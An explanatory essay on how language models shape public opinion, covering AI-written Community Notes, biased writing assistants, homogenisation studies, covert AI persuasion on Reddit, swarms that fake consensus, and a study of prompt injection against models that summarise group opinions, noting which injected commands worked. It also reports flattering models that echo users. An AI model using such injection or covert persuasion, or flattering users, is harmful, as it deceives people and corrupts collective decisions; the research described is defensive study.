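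These savings reduce the raters' authority. The Community Writer can delete a note after three ratings if its model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, although the official system needs about five to judge a note unhelpful. Its models also select which posts get a note. Its largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts for which people had written a helpful note, but only 55.8% remained after the first model dropped the least promising posts. Raters can judge only the drafts that reach them. Anyone who wants a different note has to write it, which makes the system more dependent on its human writers.

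### Whether people keep writing

People wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026, which the R Street Institute takes as a sign that AI was not displacing them. Indicator reported an 8.4% fall in the number of people writing at least one note a month, but Community Notes was already shrinking in 2025, when AI wrote very little. Neither figure covers the months when AI wrote half of the notes readers saw.

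Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but their own figures suggest that the number of helpful human notes may have fallen. The number of helpful notes per day, from AI and human writers combined, grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, all other writers together produced 0.48 × 1.86, or about 89%, of the September 2025 number. Some of those writers were also AI, so helpful human notes would have fallen by more than a tenth.

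Such a fall could mean that people had lost interest, or only that AI wrote notes before they did. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. On 42% of posts with a helpful note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and were content with it, but people might equally never have looked at the post. X could find out by delaying AI notes on randomly chosen posts and counting how many people wrote their own.

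### One family of models

Both of the Community Writer's models are versions of Grok, so one family of models now writes about half of the corrections that readers see. A blind spot in Grok, or a change its owner makes to it, can affect many notes at once, as can also happen when one model mediates for thousands of groups.

Ratings protect well against a slant that one camp can recognise, but much less well against errors that neither camp notices, or against omissions, since nobody can rate a missing note. If raters asked Grok whether one of its own notes was accurate, their ratings would not be an independent check. Other writers can supply some of the missing notes. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal, and Miller and colleagues found that human notes often did well on fast-moving stories and subjects that need nuance.

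## People who write and speak with the same models

X labels AI-written notes, but most text written with a model's help has no label. People accept a suggested phrase in an email, ask a chatbot to improve an essay or borrow an argument from its answer. If millions of people do this with a few similar models, wording, ideas or opinions could become less varied across a population, an effect called homogenisation. Each of these three can change without the others, and most studies measure only one or two.

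### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a slanted writing assistant changes what people write and what they think afterwards. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. Whenever the others paused, they saw text suggested by OpenAI's GPT-3, which is now long outdated. The researchers split these participants into two groups and used hidden instructions to make the model argue that social media is good for society in its suggestions to one group, and bad in its suggestions to the other.

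Judges who had not taken part then rated each sentence. The odds that a sentence supported the assistant's side were about twice as high among participants with an assistant as among those who wrote alone. The effect was largest among the fastest writers, so some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on their post, and participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

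The assistants changed people's opinions less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations and posts by about 0.5. Judging these people's views from their posts would therefore overestimate how much their views had changed.

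Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant argued against their view, only 30% said that its suggestions were unbalanced. The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because participants might then have felt bound by them. Afterwards they asked participants what they had thought before it, but the assistant seems to have affected these recollections too.

Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in Science Advances in March 2026, addressed this problem and several others. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

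| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Topic | Standardised tests in education | The death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Opinions before the task | Not measured | Measured weeks earlier |
| Added comparison | A list of the model's arguments, with no suggestions | Warnings before the task or explanations after it |

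In the first experiment, opinions moved towards the assistant's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. People who only read the list of arguments moved less, so new information does not explain the whole effect. The suggestions may also have worked better because they kept appearing as people wrote. In the second experiment, people with an assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while those without one did not move.

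About 30% of the assisted participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group to begin with. Still, the result makes it unlikely that people change their minds only to match words they have accepted.

Some participants in the second experiment learned beforehand that the assistant was biased and others learned it afterwards, but both groups' opinions shifted as much as those of people who were never told. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 studies, told Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear next to each biased suggestion. The team does not know whether the shift lasts for weeks or what causes it. People may adjust their opinions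 to fit what they have written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily.

All of these assistants were deliberately biased, as a persuasion tool would be, but ordinary models may have unintended slants. *IssueBench* (2025) measures these with about 2.5 million writing requests, which combine 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real use. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models leaned the same way. Such slants are probably weaker than those in the experiments, where 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side.

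Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model with many users could shift a whole population's views. This would not necessarily make those views more alike. If everyone moved half a point in the same direction, the average would change but people would disagree as much as before. The co-writing experiments are therefore good evidence that an assistant can steer opinion, but much weaker evidence that it narrows the range of opinions.

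### How alike the models' answers are

Models can narrow what people write only if the models' own answers are alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 prompts with no single right answer, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, as other researchers did with posts on Moltbook.

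When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving.

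In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated questions are too easy a comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even if the ideas differ. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72.

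Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-question pairs in one of the original tests. Much of the apparent repetition therefore comes from answering the same question, but the models still repeat ideas more than this stricter comparison would predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In the original answers from 43 models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. In new answers from 15 more recent models, 81% used a river. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, and the models look more repetitive on this topic than it suggested. Among the new answers that contained a single metaphor, 85% used a river, so if 1,000 people each asked for one metaphor and used the one they got, about 850 would write about a river.

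Time, however, was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to with a small survey, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Researchers who want to measure how varied people's answers are without AI may find it increasingly hard to recruit people who answer without it.

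### Suggestions that make Indian writing more American

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

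The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less. The researchers report overwhelming statistical significance for the rise in similarity between countries, but the evidence is weaker than their test implies because it treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

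To measure how far AI moved each group's writing towards the other's, the study compared essays written with AI in one country with essays written without it in the other. AI brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. This difference is consistent with the model having a Western slant, but Indians also took more of their text from the AI's suggestions (53%, compared with 42% for Americans), which could account for part of it.

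The emails are the best evidence of a change in style, because they mention no national dishes or festivals. A program trained to tell Indian from American emails correctly classified 83% of those written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been correct for 55% of the emails written with AI.

The evidence that people chose different things to write about is much weaker. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 Indian essays written with AI and in none of the 24 written without it. If the suggestions had no effect, all three would still fall in the AI group about one time in five. Christmas was about equally common with and without AI, although it was always the first festival the model suggested.

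People who kept their own subject sometimes described it in vaguer terms when they wrote with AI. One essay about Diwali written without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps. One written with AI also mentioned lamps, but ended by describing a time "filled with happiness and warmth". These essays were chosen as examples and don't show how often this happens.

Indian writers also repeated themselves less with AI, and the variety of words within their essays rose to the American level. An assistant can therefore make each text more varied while making the texts more alike. Writers who look only at their own essays will notice the added variety but not that their essays have become more like other people's.

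### Chatbot words in human speech

Speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted words ChatGPT uses often, because written text may have been pasted from the model. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common both in machine learning papers and in talks at the same conferences. But speakers often prepare their talks in writing, possibly with a model's help.

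In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed podcasts. The analysis now runs to April 2026 and covers about 825,000 episodes, which a program selected as unscripted conversations. To find words typical of ChatGPT, they had several OpenAI models edit texts written by people and noted which words the models added most. "Delve" was at or near the top.

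They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, based on the combined use of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated. In a sample covering all subjects it rose by only 9%, and in sports podcasts it fell slightly.

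The rise of "delve" did not last, and by early 2026 its use was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample covering all subjects. People may have started to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also use it less, and the two causes cannot be separated in the podcast data. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more frequent after its release, though the increase was clear for only 13.

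An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that speakers pick up words from chatbots. Each participant played a game in which they had to find the picture a chatbot was describing. For each object, the chatbot consistently used one of two words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break with other tasks, participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

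These results concern only wording, since someone who says "mug" means the same object as someone who says "cup". They also do not show that vocabulary is shrinking. Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT rarely uses, so speakers seem to have added the words it uses often without giving up others.

### From wording to ideas and opinions

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews the evidence on language, perspectives and reasoning. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* reports that the researchers published their argument as an opinion paper in March 2026. They describe a feedback loop. Models learn to predict probable text, so they favour common phrases and mainstream views. People who rely on the models then produce more such text, and new models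 learn from it.

The evidence is strongest for language. The review cites studies in which style became less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and others in which model output tended to reflect the views of dominant cultures. The review is more speculative about reasoning. Sourati and colleagues worry that people will value intuition and loose association less because models are trained to write step-by-step arguments.

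A later analysis by Sourati and colleagues of more than 880,000 texts, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. This suggests that a fall in stylistic variety does not by itself show that people have started to think alike. The loss of variety still matters to people who study language, because style gives clues to a writer's background, personality and mental health.

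Opinions can also change when wording does not, as they did among the people who rejected every suggestion in the 2026 experiment. Measuring style would not have detected that change. To find out whether AI is narrowing opinion, researchers therefore have to ask people for their opinions, ideally before and after they use a model, and compare the spread of the answers as well as the averages.

### What a crowd loses when its errors are shared

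Independent errors tend to cancel out in an average or a majority vote, but a shared error remains however many people take part.

Suppose 100 people estimate what a new railway line will cost. Their errors are independent, and each has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in some suitable unit. The variance of the average estimate is then 1/100, or 0.01.

Now suppose all 100 consult the same model, whose error also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to theirs. Each person gives half weight to the model and half to his or her own estimate. If *m* is the model's error and *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the error of person *i*, that person's final error is ½*m* + ½*e*<sub>*i*</sub>. Averaging over everyone shrinks the second part but leaves the first as it was:

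variance of the average = ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1/100 = 0.2525

Four independent people would have a variance of 0.25, so the crowd of 100 is now about as accurate as a group of four. A million people would hardly do better. In general, if *n* people each give the model a weight of *w*, the variance is *w*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *w*)<sup>2</sup>/*n*. The table gives the results for 100 people.

| Weight given to the model | Variance of one person's error | Variance of the average | Independent people with the same accuracy |
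|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.018 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.068 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2525 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When people give the model's estimate a weight of one half, each person is more accurate than before, because averaging two independent estimates halves the variance. Everyone therefore has a good reason to consult the model, and nobody can tell from their own results that the crowd has become less accurate.

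A sufficiently accurate model would remove the problem. If people give the model half the weight in their answers, the crowd is at least as accurate as it was without the model when the variance of the model's error is 0.03 or less, which is about the accuracy of the average of 33 independent people. On questions where models are that accurate, people should rely on them. The loss matters most on questions where a model is only slightly more accurate than the people who consult it, such as how a policy will affect a particular town.

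Using several models helps only if their errors differ. If the 100 people were divided equally among five models with independent errors, the variance would be 0.0525, equivalent to 19 independent people. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.75, the variance would be 0.2025, equivalent to about five independent people. The high similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* do not measure this correlation, because two answers can be worded similarly and still contain different mistakes.

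The crowd also looks more reliable than it is. The final estimates differ only in the half that each person contributed, so they are closer together than before. Someone who assumed they were independent would calculate a variance of 0.0025 for their average, about a hundredth of the true value. Enríquez and colleagues note that people often treat related sources as independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. This makes people overconfident in whatever the sources agree on.

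### Judgements about people, and norms

Models can also affect how people judge one another. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at sets of 12 faces and decided whether each set was more sad or more happy. They then saw a deliberately biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Working with the AI also made their own judgements more biased.

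In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits for male and female characters, first alone and then after reading short descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, while descriptions that went against them reversed the usual pattern. A model can therefore weaken a prejudice as well as strengthen it, depending on what its developers or users ask for. But the participants had the descriptions in front of them when they chose, so the result does not show a lasting change of attitude.

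Some effects continue after people stop using the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images of tissue samples in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. When they later did the task alone, they tended to make the same errors.

The experiments on the death penalty and on votes for felons come closest to testing moral judgements. None of this work shows that a social norm has changed. On Bicchieri's account, a norm also depends on what people believe others do and approve of. An assistant could affect these beliefs, for example if its advice led users to think that most people consider something rude. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants what they think other people expect, and check whether the participants were more willing to follow the rule or criticise those who broke it.

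Conventions are easier to pass on, because people can adopt them without being convinced of anything. In Yakura and colleagues' picture game, the chatbot never changed its word, much like a committed member of a naming game. Participants then used that word in descriptions meant for another person who would have had no contact with the chatbot. Yakura and colleagues also simulated a network of speakers in which one member always used the same word. The word spread much further when that member was a hub, as a chatbot with many users would be.

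The game involved only one person and one chatbot. In the budget discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran, one person talked with four agents, but those agents played invented people and the aim was to divide money. Neither experiment shows what would happen if several people and several agents had to settle on a shared rule. The people might resist the agents together, or they might copy from one another the habits they had picked up from the agents, and so spread them faster.

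### Getting more variety from models

A small change in the request can make a model's answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings of twelve requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce and choose a different one. All five increased variety on most measures based on embeddings.

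The change in ideas was smaller. Under the most effective requests, the most common idea's share of the answers fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that the labelling model could not classify. But the number of different ideas, adjusted for how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before. Some of these may have contained new ideas, and others may have been too obscure to contain a clear one. The study did not test the quality of the metaphors.

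Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method of picking a model's next word that is meant to increase variety, but the answers remained very similar. They concluded that developers should also change how they train models, so that users do not have to find the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p did not increase variety when its inventors tested it with people, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They add that companies could build better instructions into their products, so users would not have to do anything.

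Personalisation is another possibility. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o began to make Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context, so an assistant that knew more about its user might start with better ones. However, Sourati and colleagues warn in their review that a model told to write as a member of a group often gives the group's average opinion or an outsider's stereotype of it. Personalisation could therefore keep Indian essays distinct from American ones while making Indian essays more alike.

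Models may also add variety to public discussion by helping more people take part. Enríquez and colleagues point out that models can translate between languages and help people express positions they struggle to put into words. If someone who would otherwise have stayed silent contributes a new argument in a model's standard prose, the discussion gains an idea even though its style becomes more uniform. Studies that compare only finished texts cannot detect this gain, because they don't account for people who would have written nothing without a model.

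An assistant that adapts to each user's opinions would not pull everyone towards one view, but it could also stop correcting anyone. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted flattering models more and were more likely to return to them. Participants often called these models "objective" or "fair", even when the models had only repeated the participants' own views.

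## Faked and steered consensus

Writing assistants can shift opinions without anyone intending it, but some people manipulate consensus on purpose. They can fill a discussion with participants who only appear to be independent people, or hide instructions for the model that summarises it. The owner of a widely used model can also change what it tells all its users.

### How a swarm could fake agreement

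Fake accounts used to be fairly easy to spot because many of them posted the same text on rigid schedules. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models remove this weakness. It describes a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little supervision and can work across several platforms.

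1. Each agent builds up a history as a member of some community. It remembers earlier conversations and uses the local slang, so other members have little reason to doubt it.
2. The agents coordinate on a message but express it differently and post at different times. Detectors that look for accounts behaving alike then have less to find.
3. The agents try out many versions, see which ones get a response and spread the successful ones.
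4. They plant the same view in communities that usually disagree, and like one another's posts. The view then seems to have support on all sides.
5. Readers treat this support as evidence. Some adopt the view and repeat it, which adds real voices to the fake ones.

The last step depends on correlation neglect, in which readers count linked posts as separate evidence. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a claim is true, and ten strangers endorse it. If each stranger independently judges such claims correctly 60% of the time, the odds that the claim is true rise to (0.6/0.4)<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1. If one operator wrote all ten posts and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, the odds are still even, though the posts may look the same to the reader.

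Schroeder and colleagues present the harm to democracy as conditional and do not document a swarm with all five properties. The closest evidence that planted participants can change a human group's behaviour comes from Centola and colleagues' naming experiment, where confederates overturned a convention once they made up about a quarter of the group. Reaching that share of a national debate would take a great many accounts. A swarm might need fewer if it held well-connected positions, as committed agents did in simulated model populations. However, Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to work at the edges of networks, where mobilisation often begins.

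### Covert accounts on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their view, even partly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure.

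1. A program skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three kinds of comment.
2. Generic comments used only the post itself. For personalised comments, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Community-style comments came from a model trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas.
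3. The program produced 16 drafts, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. One of the researchers' accounts posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

| Kind of comment | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Written by people | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

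Guessing personal details made no clear difference, since the first two intervals overlap almost completely. The advantage over people is large but less certain than it looks, because the researchers randomised only the kind of AI comment, so the human comments are not a proper control group. They also dropped 583 of 1,061 posts because someone had since deleted them. If none of those posts had earned a delta, and the three groups were equal in size, the overall AI rate would fall from 14.6% to about 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

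The experiment tested covert persuasion but not faked consensus, because posters were responding to one persuasive stranger at a time. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive of the comments that moderators later released with Reddit's permission. The archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so the experimenters almost never put two of their comments in the same discussion. (The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a higher total of 1,783 comments.)

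But they were often responding to an invented person. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, some accounts posed as rape survivors, and others as Black people who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers state in their draft that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content, so they presumably saw these claims and let them through. They also falsely told the profiling model that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

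The university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community in April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. The researchers then decided not to publish, so only the short draft describes the results. The ethics committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before such studies.

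### Comments on a Californian air-quality rule

Someone trying to influence a public body may need to convince only a few officials that the public agrees. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against rules meant to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The board had received more than 20,000 opposing comments, which a spokesperson called "an unusually high number", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*.

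The Los Angeles Times later obtained public records showing that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". District staff confirmed this, according to the newspaper's report in Government Technology. Public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for the campaign. When staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written to the agency or did not know about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). The advocates also pointed to similar allegations against CiviClick in North Carolina.

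The use of AI does not in itself make such comments fake. A resident who uses a program to word an objection still holds that objection, and organised campaigns also supplied most of the responses to the Independent Water Commission in England and Wales. The three denials are more serious because they suggest that someone used people's names without their knowledge. It is unclear whether this happened three times or thousands, or how much of the text AI wrote. Planning Magazine reports only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails.

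The effect on the vote is also uncertain. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides, so even a modest influence could have decided it. But board members may have had other reasons to vote against the rules, and a consultant who sells campaigns has an interest in claiming that one succeeded.

### Instructions hidden in submissions

A single submission may be able to control a group statement drafted by a model, without anyone inventing fake residents. The model receives its own instructions and the participants' opinions as one stretch of text, so if a participant submits something worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection.

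*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested such attacks using opinions that people had written for the Habermas Machine study. The tests used 62 yes-or-no policy questions and seven fairly small models. In each test, an attack replaced one member's opinion, and a model wrote a group statement. A classifier then judged whether the statement supported the policy, opposed it or was ambiguous. The analysis included only cases where the model's statement had matched the majority view before the attack.

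| Statement before the attack | Became agreement after an attack in favour | Became disagreement after an attack against |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | – | 35.3% |
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement | 58% | – |

Evenly split groups, where a false report of agreement matters most, were the most vulnerable, probably because no clear majority anchored the statement. Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or made-up statistics. The attacks therefore seem to have worked more by being treated as instructions than by being persuasive. With nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

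Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences, one after another, to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

| Defences in use | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| The program also reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

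In the second row, the detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements still changed. The model could hardly have followed attacks that had been deleted. But each attack had replaced a real opinion, and the untrained model was poor at working out a majority. The missing opinion or a miscount may therefore explain many of the changes. A control that replaced an opinion with harmless text would show how much of the original 57.9% was due to the attacks.

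This may also be why training the model to count helped most. The full set of defences has drawbacks, however. It changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. It also makes the statement follow the majority's position, whereas the Habermas Machine gave dissenters somewhat more weight after they had written critiques. Reducing opinions to lists of reasons can remove nuance.

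Attackers can study any published detector and design submissions to get past it. An earlier version of the research, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), used a different training method and found that it gave limited protection when the consensus was ambiguous.

Members of a Habermas Machine group could vote down a statement that an attacker had manipulated, and Gudiño-Rosero suggests similar votes for other systems. Another suggestion, which the Habermas Machine's developers also make, is to combine local statements in stages so that one attack affects only one small group. Neither protection exists when a ministry reads a single summary of thousands of replies.

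An attacker can also try to influence a model before anyone uses it, by filling the web with text for it to train on. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant for the programs that collect training data. This is good evidence of an attempt, but it does not show how much the network changed any model's answers.

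### Changes made by a chatbot's owner

A company that runs a chatbot can steer it more directly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that normally comes before every user's message. In 2025, changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, repeatedly altered its public answers.

- In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.
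- On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.
- In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said that an update had been live for 16 hours, with instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. According to the company, these led Grok to echo users' extremist views.

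The May episode is the clearest case of steering, since someone wanted a particular political answer. The July episode looks more like a change of style that had consequences xAI did not intend. Both show how quickly one edit can reach every user of a chatbot, whereas someone running fake accounts has to win an audience for each account.

People noticed the changes in May and July because the answers were so strange. A slight preference for one side's arguments would be much harder to spot, and most people in the co-writing experiments missed even a strong slant. After the May episode, xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can check them for political instructions, but they have to trust that the published prompts are the ones in use, and the prompts would not show a slant that comes from training.

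*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a chatbot's hidden slant can change people's views. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

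A chatbot's owner therefore seems to gain little from waiting for a subject to come up. A one-point shift could still decide a close referendum if the chatbot reached most voters and pushed them all the same way. The biased writing assistants had larger effects, perhaps partly because the task kept people focused on the disputed subject.

### Persuasive power and actual reach

Models can be very persuasive once they have someone's attention. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and earn a £1,000 bonus. After practising against the AI, the experts could match it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.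 Its advantage seems to come largely from supplying more information faster. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Real influence campaigns first have to find an audience. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People ran that campaign, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could make such campaigns cheaper and faster. Cheaper posts do not guarantee more readers, though. Jaidka and Ahmed mention reports of influence campaigns that used language models to write comments and invent personas but failed to attract much of an audience.

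Claims that AI has already swung elections need similar care. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a fake recording of a Slovak candidate discussing vote-rigging, which circulated days before the close 2023 election. Altman writes that the recording may have swayed the result, but its timing alone cannot show how many people changed their votes because of it. His most alarming example is a fictional 2029 referendum that AI personas win by creating an illusion of popular consensus.

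None of these studies isolates the effect of a fake crowd. Researchers could do so by showing people the same arguments from either one account or twenty seemingly unconnected ones, then measuring their opinions some weeks later. They should also ask what participants think other people believe, since a faked majority might silence dissenters or create a norm without persuading anyone.

### Defences and their cost to anonymity

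Platforms can look for accounts that coordinate, without judging whether their posts are true. According to the researchers' draft, no user on r/changemyview publicly suspected the Zurich accounts. But Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of them before the experiment became public (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Platforms can see technical data that users can't, so they may catch accounts whose writing looks human.

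Fake campaigns are hard to detect because genuine campaigners also coordinate. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of real ones. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people. A platform that banned them all could silence the protest movements it meant to protect. Schroeder and colleagues propose labels that let users hide suspicious posts, public audits of detectors and a way to correct false alarms. They also want outside researchers to test detectors on simulated swarms, though swarm operators will keep adapting.

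Proof of personhood goes further by requiring evidence that a real person is behind each account. The simplest version, checking everyone's identity documents, would exclude the millions of people online who have none. It would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity. Biometric checks such as face or iris scans also raise privacy problems.

Schroeder and colleagues favour verified but anonymous posting. A trusted body could check each person once and issue a cryptographic credential. The person could then prove to a website that they have it without revealing their name. A well-designed system could also limit each person to one account per site, which would make large swarms expensive. But people could sell their credentials or have them stolen, and someone with a valid credential can still post whatever a model writes. The issuing body would also have the power to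 exclude people.

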